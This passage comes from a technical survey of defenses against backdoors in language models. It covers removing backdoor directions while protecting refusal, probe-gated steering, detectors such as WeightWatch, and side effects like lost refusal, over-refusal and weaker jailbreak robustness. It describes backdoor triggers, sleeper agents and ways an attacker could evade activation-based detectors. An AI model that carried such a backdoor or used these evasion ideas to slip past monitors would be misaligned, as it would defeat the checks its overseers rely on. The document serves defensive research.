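Adding back the missing amounts along $R$ alone would also restore some of the backdoor direction $b$, because $R$ and $b$ overlap. The second term cancels the part along $b$. In the two-entry example, $V$ is (1, −0.75). If an earlier edit had lowered the refusal component by 0.4, the correction would add (0.4, −0.3), which restores the 0.4 and has no component along $b$.

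Kim and colleagues find $C$ by ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert C z_i - d_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert C\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large coefficients. Without the penalty, many different matrices could fit the data equally well, because $z$ has more entries than there are examples. For the insult backdoor, there are about 1,200 examples, taken from four token positions in each of 200 answers to harmful requests and 100 answers to ordinary ones.

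For Gemma, the correction uses a linear approximation of the rescaling step that follows each MLP. The type of regression used to fit it doesn't seem to matter much. Two alternatives changed the harmful-response rate by at most 1.3 points in either direction, and neither was consistently better.

### Results across the backdoors

The harmful-response rate before and after the full method varied widely:

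| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 47.5% → 53.4% | 37.4% → 41.4% |
| Insult, year | 64.3% → 67.3% | 57.0% → 28.5% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 6.8% → 15.9% | 4.4% → 6.9% |
| Refusal, year | 4.4% → 8.7% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| API key, "BadMagic" | 23.1% → 24.0% | 24.8% → 24.7% |
| API key, year | 23.4% → 23.9% | 24.8% → 22.8% |

The harmful-response rate rose by an average of 3.95 points in Gemma and fell by an average of 3.74 points in Qwen. The Qwen average fell because of one model, the one with the year-triggered insult, where the edit may have restored refusals that the insult training had weakened. In the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

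The API-key backdoors changed least, which makes sense because their directions overlap least with refusal. In Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, the overlap and the rise both increase from API key to insult to refusal. In Qwen, the refusal backdoor had the largest overlap but a smaller rise than the insult backdoor, though the edit also left more of the refusal backdoor in place.

A fall in harmful responses doesn't necessarily mean that removing a backdoor direction made the model safer. When Kim and colleagues estimated the insult direction from only the last token of the prompt and removed it from Gemma without protecting refusal, the harmful-response rate fell by 18.8 points, but the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. The edit may only have made the model more reluctant to answer. The accidental trigger rate (ATR) also rose, which fits this explanation because the keyword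 list for insults includes a phrase typical of refusals.

### Backdoors that produce refusals

As noted earlier, refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, because NEEDLE also protects refusal. The four results, in order of how much of the backdoor survived, are:

| Model and trigger | ASR after | Rise in harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma, year | 6.5% | 4.3 points |
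| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 11.5% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen, year | 15.5% | 1.7 points |

Harmful responses increased more when the edit removed the backdoor more completely. Four results from two models can't establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if the backdoor and ordinary refusal share part of their mechanism. The increases were also large relative to the starting counts. In Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, the count rose from about 51 to 119.

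In the two-entry example, the protected edit can leave part of such a backdoor's push toward refusal in place. Suppose a module writes (0.5, 1) on a clean prompt and the trigger adds three times $b$, or (1.8, 2.4), for a total of (2.3, 3.4). The protected edit removes the component along $b$ but keeps the refusal component at 2.3, although it would be 0.5 without the trigger.

Kim and colleagues partly deal with this in the correction step. For refusal backdoors, they add triggered prompts to the regression data and use the refusal components from the matching clean prompts as targets. The correction then learns to lower refusal on triggered prompts while restoring it on harmful ones. This may be why the edit removes most of the backdoor despite the conflict between the two aims.

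Mahmoud and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a different defense, which blocks shared features during training to prevent backdoors from forming. They found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than most others, and they also suspect that these backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary safety behavior. Yet suppressing a single feature at runtime, as described earlier, removed a refusal backdoor completely.

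### Lost refusal and over-refusal

A defense can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse (lost refusal) or refuse harmless ones that it used to answer (over-refusal).

Projecting out $b$ can both weaken refusal of harmful requests and increase refusal of harmless ones. The edit changes an activation's component along a refusal direction $r$ by $-(r\cdot b)(b\cdot h)$, so the sign of the change depends on the sign of the activation's component along $b$. If the cosine between $r$ and $b$ is 0.6, a harmful request with a component of 2 along $b$ loses 1.2 from its refusal component, while a harmless request with a component of −1 gains 0.6. If the defender has centered the component along $b$ on clean prompts, its average over those prompts is zero, and some prompts will usually have positive components and others negative ones.

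Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts need to be reported separately, because a combined accuracy score can stay the same even when refusal changes drastically. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused exactly half of each group and so had an accuracy of 50%. When they steered Gemma-2-9B along the direction for refusing to help with crimes, it refused all 200 prompts, and its accuracy was still 50%.

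*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* gives an example of each kind of damage from vectors that were not meant to affect refusal. In Qwen models, steering toward a trait the study labels self-awareness reduced refusals of harmless prompts, while steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. The first vector points away from refusal and the second points toward it.

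Kim and colleagues don't report a dedicated over-refusal test. For the refusal backdoors, the ATR is a partial substitute because it counts refusals of ordinary prompts, and it was at most 1.5% after the edit. But ordinary prompts are easy to recognize as harmless, and over-refusal is more likely on requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer.

### Refusal under jailbreaks

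A model can keep refusing plainly worded harmful requests but become easier to jailbreak, so that it complies more often when someone rewords a request or adds text around it. Goyal and Daumé's earlier result, where one steering method had this effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, came from a larger test. They used five steering methods to make four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters refuse fewer harmless requests. Then they checked the models' general abilities and their safety on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak text.

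They took care to preserve proper refusals. Four of the five methods learned from examples that included refusals of harmful requests, and the fifth was the orthogonal direction described earlier. They also chose steering strengths that raised compliance with harmless requests but not with harmful ones. The table gives the share of safe responses before steering and the range of changes across the five methods.

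| Model | Plain requests, before | Change | With jailbreak text, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 points | 60% | −18 to −5 points |
| Llama 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 points | 92% | −15 to −8 points |
| Gemma 2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 to −10 points |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Gemma, every method slightly improved safety on plain requests but made jailbreaks more successful, so a defender who tested only plain requests would have concluded that steering had made the model safer.

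Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the Qwen model's activations. Adding jailbreak text to harmful requests moved their activations much closer to those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region would therefore also make it more likely to answer the disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a two-dimensional plot of one layer.

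Unlike a backdoor defense, these methods were designed to reduce refusals. But *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for a purpose unrelated to refusal can also weaken safety. One vector, computed from harmless requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, made models write answers in that structured data format. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. In the three models tested, steering also made harmful requests more likely to succeed, especially in combination with jailbreaks.

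Xiong and colleagues traced the effect to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering made the usual opening of a refusal less likely. Once a model has begun to answer, it tends to continue. Because the change in next-token probabilities was concentrated in those first tokens, an average over a long answer can hide it. Kim and colleagues average KL divergence over whole answers, using ordinary instructions and coding requests as the clean prompts. A defender could also measure KL divergence on harmful requests and report the first few tokens separately.

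A defender may also be able to predict the risk before running jailbreak tests, by measuring a steering vector's cosine with the main refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that this cosine correlated strongly with the vector's effect on jailbreak success in five of six models (−0.92 to −0.95). Vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks more successful. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

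Removing a backdoor direction can make a model less safe even when that direction has a low cosine with one refusal direction. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the cosine was 0.11, but plain removal still raised the harmful-response rate by 14 points. Correcting for one refusal direction prevents only part of the harm. In the steering-vector study, removing the part of each vector that lay along the main refusal direction reduced the average effect on jailbreak success by 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues got a similar 17% reduction in harm from protecting one direction. Other refusal directions may account for the remaining effect, or later layers may recreate the removed component.

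Whether NEEDLE makes models easier to jailbreak is still unknown. Kim and colleagues report a single rate for all 749 harmful requests, with no separate result for jailbreaks. A defender could test this by giving the backdoored and edited models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak text, leaving the backdoor's trigger out of every prompt.

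## Steering only when a probe suspects the trigger

The steering experiments described so far edited activations on every prompt, although nearly all prompts a deployed model receives are clean. In gated steering, a detector scores each prompt, and the edit applies only when the score is high enough. The model runs unchanged on every other prompt, so an edit that would do a lot of harm if always on may do very little on average.

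### How a gate works

Most designs follow roughly the same steps:

1. The software reads the model's activation at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt.
2. A probe turns the activation $h$ into a score. A common choice is a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$, with weights learned from triggered and clean examples.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the software subtracts, projects or clamps at the same layer or at later ones.
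5. While the model writes its answer, the software either keeps the edit on or scores each new token again.

A model computes its layers in order, so a score from a probe at layer 15 comes too late to change layer 10 unless the software runs the prompt a second time. A probe before layer 10 avoids the second run.

If the probe scores every token again, the edit can switch itself off. Removing the backdoor direction lowers the score at every layer after the edit. If the probe reads one of those layers, the score may drop below the threshold, and the backdoor can then return. The defender can avoid this by placing the probe before the edited layer or by leaving the edit on for the rest of the answer. With the second option, one false positive affects the rest of the answer.

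Checking every token also creates more chances for a false positive. In the earlier worked example, where clean states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 along the backdoor direction, about one clean state in 740 lies above 5. If the tokens of a 200-token prompt were independent, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one exceeded 5. Real tokens are not independent, but the false-positive rate per prompt can still be far higher than the rate per token.

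A cap and a gate both act only above a threshold, but a cap lowers triggered states only to that threshold, while a gate can return them to the clean mean. In the same example, a gate that fires above 5 and clamps to 2 brings the triggered mean to 2. It moves clean states by an RMS of 0.12, compared with 1 for a clamp that is always on and 0.01 for the cap.

### What false positives cost

Let $f$ be the share of clean prompts on which the gate fires, and let $C$ be the average loss on clean prompts when the edit is always on. If the flagged clean prompts are typical of clean prompts in general, then

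$$\text{average loss with the gate} = f \times C$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. The probe catches 99% of these and also fires on 1% of clean prompts, and always-on steering lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 4 points. For a million prompts, the numbers are:

| | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts steered | 100 | 99 |
| Clean prompts steered | 999,900 | 9,999 |
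| Average loss on clean prompts | 4 points | 0.04 points |
| Clean answers spoiled | about 40,000 | about 400 |

The gate prevents 99% of the damage that steering does to answers on clean prompts. About 99% of the prompts it flags are still clean (9,999 of 10,098), because clean prompts are much more common than triggered ones. This is a good reason to steer flagged prompts rather than refuse them. Refusing would leave all 9,999 clean prompts unanswered, while steering spoils about 400 of their answers.

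The gate also misses one trigger in 100. If the backdoor works every time without a defense and 3% of the time under steering, the attack success rate with the gate is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 4%. That average may understate the risk, since an attacker who finds a wording the probe misses can reuse it.

### Prompts that resemble the trigger

The formula fails if the flagged clean prompts are atypical, which they probably are. A probe is most likely to fire on prompts that resemble the trigger, and the edit may do more harm to those than to other prompts. Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024", 1% of clean prompts mention a recent year, and the probe flags exactly those. If steering ruins 40% of the answers to them, the average loss across all clean prompts is 0.4 percentage points. That loss would barely show on a benchmark with few dates, but someone using the model on records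 with recent dates would find it close to useless.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of concentrated damage for defenses against jailbreaks. For each of 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests that resembled it. Five of the harmless requests kept the original's structure, and five reused its alarming words. They tested four steering methods, three of which adapt to the prompt, and found that a model could begin refusing many of the harmless requests while its MMLU score stayed nearly the same.

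A defender could build the same kind of test around a backdoor trigger. For the year trigger, neighboring prompts might include "Current year: 1987" and an ordinary question about events in 2024.

There is also evidence that prompts resembling a trigger change a backdoored model's activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measured how much the two models' activations differed on new prompts. The table shows how far the average difference was above that of an ordinary benign group, in standard deviations. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the backdoor.

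| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A deployment tag (a sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A threshold of 5 would catch the average triggered prompt in all five models, but it would also flag the average near-trigger prompt in two of them. Even plain questions about Harry Potter, without the obsession, scored 6.1. The defender therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model and include near-trigger prompts in the calibration.

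These scores measure the total difference between two models rather than the component along a backdoor direction, so a probe for one direction might separate the groups better or worse. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained some of the models on near misses as examples of when not to misbehave. Without such examples, the backdoor can activate on near misses too. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, gave up on training one version of a sleeper agent because the word "2024" was enough to trigger it. In a model like that, a gate that fires on near misses would sometimes be correct, because some of them would activate the backdoor.

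### How well detectors find triggered prompts

When the defender knew the trigger, Yu and colleagues' probes detected it with 90 to 100% accuracy, but a probe that decides when to steer needs accuracy near the top of that range. If a probe is 90% accurate on both clean and triggered prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, only about one in 1,100 steered prompts contains it. Small tests can't confirm that a probe is accurate enough, because one with no false positives on 200 clean prompts could still have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

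Detection is much harder when the detector was built from a different backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues took directions and sparse-autoencoder features from a jailbreak backdoor and used them, without retraining, to detect the triggers of other backdoors in six models. They report AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The mean-difference direction scored 0.47 to 0.67, and the best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87. The single-feature scores are probably optimistic, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature was best. A classifier that combined ten features scored 0.60 to 0.81.

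An AUROC of 0.87 may sound good, but it is far too low for a gate. If clean and triggered scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, we can calculate what each AUROC allows:

| AUROC | Triggers caught if 1% of clean prompts are flagged | Clean prompts flagged if 99% of triggers are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.87 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.9995 | 99% | 1% |

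The worked example uses the probe in the last row, which has an AUROC of 0.87. If its threshold were set to catch 99% of triggers, the gate would steer most clean prompts and avoid only about a quarter of the degradation that always-on steering causes.

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes, which were built from general questions about misbehavior, are the best-known case of detection without triggered examples. Similar probes have done worse on other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two versions, which had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Zhong and Raghunathan tried such probes on a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but separated triggered from untriggered prompts imperfectly. If these probes decided when to steer, they might apply steering mainly to harmful requests, where lost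 refusal matters most.

A gate can detect a trigger without reading activations. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. A trigger shifts the large model toward the attacker's response, which a clean draft model doesn't predict, so the acceptance rate changes. Monitoring this rate adds no model computation, but the change appears only after the answer has begun, so the software might have to discard the first words and start again with steering on.

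### Conditional activation steering

Lee and colleagues introduced a simple gate for refusal in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Steering toward refusal on every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Their method, CAST, therefore uses two vectors: a behavior vector $v$ that produces refusal, and a condition vector $c$ that represents the kind of prompt to refuse. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the rule, the software adds the behavior vector when the cosine between the activation and the condition vector is high enough:

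$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad\text{if}\quad \cos(h, c) > \theta$$

For a backdoor, $c$ could represent the trigger, and $v$ could be the backdoor direction with its sign reversed.

In the CAST baseline described in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the software checks the condition only while it processes the prompt. The defender chooses the layer and threshold by searching the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model, for the setting with the best F1 score on harmful and harmless training prompts.

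An F1 score from a balanced set of prompts is a poor guide to how well a probe performs when triggers are rare. The probe in the worked example would have an F1 of 0.99 on equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, but only about 0.02 when one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A defender should choose the threshold by its false-positive rate on a large sample of ordinary traffic.

Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. They also note that a flawed behavior vector can produce inconsistent refusals even when the gate fires correctly. Similarly, a backdoor defense with a perfect gate would still fail if its edit didn't suppress the backdoor.

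### Graded gates

A hard gate applies either the whole edit or none of it. A graded gate adjusts the strength to the probe's confidence. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this separately for each token and layer. If $T(h)$ is the steered activation and $g(h)$ is the probe's output, between 0 and 1, their method (DSAS) uses

$$h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

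When $T$ is projection, this becomes $h' = h - g(h)\,b\,(b\cdot h)$, so the gate value is the fraction of the component along $b$ that is removed. In the worked example, a gate value of 0.1 reduces this component from 2 to 1.8 in a typical clean state, and a value of 0.9 reduces it from 10 to 1 in a typical triggered state.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one logistic probe per layer on 32 examples of the unwanted behavior and 32 neutral control examples. An activation has many more entries than there are examples, so they first reduce the activations to five dimensions to prevent overfitting. In one demonstration, which steers a model away from bananas, the controls copy the structure of the banana sentences but change the subject. For example, a sentence about the scientific name of the banana plant becomes one about the scientific name of the domestic cat. Near-trigger prompts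 could serve as similar controls for a backdoor.

Their main test was reducing toxic language. For each method, they picked the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered the MMLU score by no more than 3%, both relative to the original model. CAA here is ordinary steering with a mean-difference vector. Each cell gives the toxicity rate, then the MMLU score.

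| Model | No steering | CAA, always on | CAA with DSAS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5%, 60.8 | 13.7%, 60.0 | 8.6%, 59.8 | 11.5%, 59.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5%, 53.1 | 4.5%, 51.8 | 3.5%, 51.8 | 14.1%, 53.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4%, 74.2 | 14.2%, 73.1 | 9.8%, 73.0 | 11.1%, 74.3 |

With DSAS, MMLU scores are almost the same as with always-on steering, but toxicity is lower. The gate allowed stronger steering within the same limits on damage. A defender satisfied with the original amount of suppression could instead use the gate to reduce the damage.

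CAST kept the MMLU scores of two models intact, but in Gemma it removed much less toxicity than always-on steering did. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that CAST's gate often failed to fire, and that once it fired it stayed on for the whole answer. A missed detection does little harm when the aim is to lower average toxicity, but with a backdoor each miss can let an attack succeed.

In theory, a graded gate should often do less harm than a hard gate that moves clean activations by the same average amount. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the activations move. A graded gate that applies a tenth of the edit to every clean prompt would therefore cause about 1% of the KL divergence caused by always applying the full edit, while a hard gate that applies the full edit to a tenth of clean prompts would cause 10%. Dang and Ngo's results on repetitive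 text are consistent with this, as removing half of a direction did far less damage than removing all of it.

The graded gate steers the model slightly on every clean prompt, so the defender can no longer promise that unflagged prompts get exactly the original model. It may also do too little when the probe is unsure. At a gate value of 0.5, a triggered component of 10 falls only to 5, which may still set off the backdoor. If the probe has learned nothing, its output stays near 0.5 for every prompt, and the result is always-on steering at half strength.

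### Gates on planted backdoors

The most direct test of a gate on planted backdoors uses small text classifiers, not chat models. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of backdoor in BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, on four classification tasks. The triggers were rare words, a sentence, a sentence structure and a Biblical style.

Yi and colleagues' detector can be used without knowing the trigger. It counts how many of the model's neurons are within three standard deviations of their clean average, and flags an input if too few are. The edit then limits each neuron's activation to a range learned from clean text. Yi and colleagues varied the share of clean inputs that the detector could flag, and also ran the edit without the detector. The results are averages over all tasks and attacks.

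| Clean inputs flagged (target) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| 20% | 93.1% | 73.7% | 23.9% |
| 30% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 23.1% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| All (no gate) | 90.7% | 75.3% | 22.3% |

At the 20% setting, the gate preserved 2.4 points of clean accuracy but raised the attack success rate by 1.6 points. The results fit the formula for false positives quite well. Between the 10% and 40% settings, clean accuracy fell by about 0.23 points for every additional 10% of clean inputs flagged. Extending that line to 100% predicts an accuracy of 91.2% with no gate, close to the measured 90.7%. Steering therefore does not seem to harm accuracy more on the flagged inputs than on the others, but these test sets were not designed to include clean inputs that resemble the triggers.

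Zhong and Raghunathan come closest to the same design in larger language models. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the original base model but not the trigger. It works as follows:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the main directions of the difference, 40 per layer.
2. It runs ordinary conversations through the suspect model and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction.
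3. If a new prompt or answer falls outside the recorded range for some direction, it flags the input.
4. In steering mode, it projects out the flagged direction and keeps doing so for all later tokens.

In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100% of triggered completions. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations and at most 0.39% of MMLU questions. Even if steering had made the answer to every flagged question wrong, the MMLU score would have fallen by at most 0.39 points.

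In the ninth setup, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included them. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the answer began rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common words explain only part of the problem.

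Mahmoud and colleagues also tested directions from weight differences and got AUROCs of only 0.25 to 0.63. Their result is compatible with WeightWatch's because they took the directions from one backdoored model and applied them to others, while WeightWatch computes them for the model it monitors.

For backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan report how many inputs they flagged, but their steering results come from models trained to forget certain topics. It is therefore unclear how often steering would produce a good answer to a flagged prompt that contains the trigger, or how much it would worsen the answer to a flagged clean prompt.

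In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of its clean predecessor, then let the fine-tuned model's later layers produce the answer. This suppressed two planted backdoors, although one required the replacement to be at a late layer. They applied it to prompts they knew to be triggered, which is equivalent to having a perfect gate. With an imperfect gate, a false positive would give a clean prompt the predecessor's behavior, which lacks some of what the fine-tuning taught. The defender would also need access to the clean predecessor.

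None of these studies compares gated with always-on steering on clean prompts in a backdoored chat model. The case for gating such a model combines detection rates from one set of experiments with steering results from another. For example, if the false-positive rate is 0.5% and always-on steering loses 4 points, the formula gives a loss of 0.02 points. This estimate assumes that the detector works equally well on the defender's traffic and that the clean prompts it flags are typical. The defender could check it by running the same edit with and without the gate and reporting separate results for ordinary prompts, near-trigger prompts and flagged clean prompts.

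An attacker who expects a gate can try to evade it. Yi and colleagues trained backdoors to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, which lowered their defense's accuracy on triggered inputs by 1 to 14 points. Hiding can also weaken the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried something similar with the Harry Potter backdoor, even the mildest version cut the rate at which the trigger worked from 100% to below 50%. WeightWatch may be easier to evade. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an attacker could shuffle the order of the entries in the model's activations, which would spoil the comparison with the base model but also make the weight difference suspiciously large.

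## Steering vectors trained to leave clean outputs unchanged

A mean-difference vector is computed from activations alone, without any limit on how much it changes clean outputs. A defender can instead train the vector with a penalty for changing those outputs, restrict the steering so that it is zero on clean activations, or train the model to tolerate the vector. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on refusal, jailbreaks and character traits, and have very little evidence on backdoors.

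### A penalty on clean outputs

Let $p$ be the undefended model's next-token probabilities and $p_v$ the probabilities after adding a vector $v$ at one layer. The defender looks for the vector that minimizes

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(v) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{clean}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_v(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The backdoor term measures how much of the backdoor survives on triggered prompts. The negative log probability of the answer the model gives without the trigger is a better choice for this term than the log probability of the target response, which would be low even if the model produced gibberish. The KL term is the average change in the model's outputs on a sample of clean prompts.

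The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. At zero, the training ignores clean prompts, and at a very large value the vector shrinks to almost nothing and the backdoor stays. For small vectors we can work out what happens in between. The backdoor term falls by about $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the direction in which it falls fastest. The KL term is about $\tfrac12 v^\top F v$, where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive clean outputs are to movement in each direction. If $F$ has an inverse, the best vector is

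$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,F^{-1}g$$

Doubling $\lambda$ halves the vector and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. The factor $F^{-1}$ turns the vector away from directions that strongly affect clean outputs. For example, if $g = (1, 1)$, $\lambda = 1$ and clean outputs are nine times as sensitive to the second entry as to the first, the best vector is (1, 0.11). A vector along $g$ that weakened the backdoor equally, (0.56, 0.56), would cause about 2.8 times as much KL divergence.

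*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* comes closest to training a vector to leave clean outputs unchanged. It finds refusal directions by gradient descent, with a KL term that penalizes changes in the model's answers to harmless instructions when the direction is projected out. *CANS* (2026) steers individual neurons and limits how much the outputs can change. It finds that larger KL divergence is associated with larger losses of general capability.

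The penalty covers only the clean prompts in the sample, and its average can be low even when the outputs on a few of them change a lot. If the sample contains no math, the penalty does not measure damage to math ability. *WRDO* (2026) gives an example from work on removing refusal. Heretic, a tool that searches for edits with a low KL divergence from the original model, kept perplexity close to normal but lowered scores by 40 points on MMLU and 65 on GSM8K. A defender should therefore also measure KL divergence on kinds of prompts left out of the training sample.

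### Correcting a vector that weakens safety

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) starts from finished mean-difference vectors that make a model more corrigible (willing to accept correction), more power-seeking or more self-aware, but also make jailbreaks more successful. Li and Kasneci claim that the harm comes from a separable part of each vector that contributes little to the intended effect. The ICML 2026 version is titled *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the conditional gate of the same name.

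The method learns a direction $r$ of length one, removes the vector's component along it, and stretches the result back to the original length:

$$\tilde v = v - r\,(r\cdot v), \qquad v^* = \tilde v\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert\tilde v\rVert}$$

It chooses $r$ to solve a constrained problem:

$$\min_r\ L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon_e,\quad L_{\text{false refusal}}\le\varepsilon_f$$

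- $L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much probability the steered model has taken away from typical refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", in the first four tokens of its answers to harmful requests.
- $L_{\text{effect}}$ is the KL divergence between the corrected and original vectors' outputs on prompts that bring out the intended behavior.
- $L_{\text{false refusal}}$ measures how much probability the steered model has added to refusal words on harmless requests. Li and Kasneci set its limit, $\varepsilon_f$, to zero.

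For the two refusal losses, they use only the part of the KL divergence that comes from a set $R$ of refusal words:

$$D_R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s\in R} p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The safety loss, unlike full KL divergence, can be negative. It drops below zero when the steered model is more likely to refuse than the unsteered one, so the training rewards extra refusal as well as restored refusal.

A fixed $\lambda$ for each constraint would need tuning for every vector. Li and Kasneci instead use primal-dual updates, which alternate between improving $r$ by gradient descent and adjusting the weights:

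$$\lambda_e \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_e + \eta\,(L_{\text{effect}}-\varepsilon_e)\big)$$

and likewise for false refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, $\lambda_e$ starts at 0.4, $\eta$ is 0.25 and $\varepsilon_e$ is 0.003. If the effect loss were 0.043, the weight would rise by 0.01, and it would keep rising until the loss fell to the limit. Once the loss is below the limit, the weight falls again and the training can concentrate on safety. The defender therefore chooses how much damage to allow and leaves the weights to the algorithm, although nothing guarantees that it finds the best solution or meets the limits exactly.

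Training used 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 800 or 900 prompts for each behavior. It took about 90 minutes on one GPU for the two smaller models. The table gives jailbreak success averaged over the three behaviors and seven settings, with the worst case in parentheses. The settings are plain requests and six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in training.

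| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Main refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The corrected vectors produced 105%, 88% and 113% of the original change in behavior, with the models in the same order. False refusals on XSTest, an over-refusal test, were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. Averaged over behaviors, each jailbreak's success rate was at most 4.6 points above its unsteered rate, even with stronger steering. The increase could be larger for a single behavior. With the strongest corrigibility steering in Llama, one jailbreak's success rate was still 12.5 points above its unsteered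 rate.

Both limits turned out to be necessary. Li and Kasneci dropped them in turn for the corrigibility vector in Llama, and measured changes from the unsteered model:

| Vector | Jailbreak success | Behavior score (0–10) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 points | +1.7 | −1.8 points |
| Corrected, both limits | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Corrected, no false-refusal limit | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
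| Corrected, no effect limit | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Corrected, neither limit | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

With no limits, the easiest way to make the model safe was to make it refuse about half of the harmless requests. Dropping only the effect limit still raised false refusals by 9.8 points, even though training was supposed to allow no increase. That limit on false refusals probably did not carry over to the test, because it applied to the first few tokens of answers to the training prompts, while the test used different prompts and a judge that read whole answers.

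### Is the harmful part really separable?

The results show that a vector can keep its effect without making jailbreaks much easier. They are weaker evidence that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part. Because of the stretching step, some choice of $r$ can turn $v$ into any vector of the same length that points less than 90° away from it. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0.8, -0.6)$, the corrected vector is (0.6, 0.8), whose larger component is perpendicular to $v$. The method can therefore add a push toward refusal as well as remove a push away from it. The Qwen 7B result suggests that it did, because removing only a harmful part should return jailbreak success to about 24.5%, but it fell to 15.7%.

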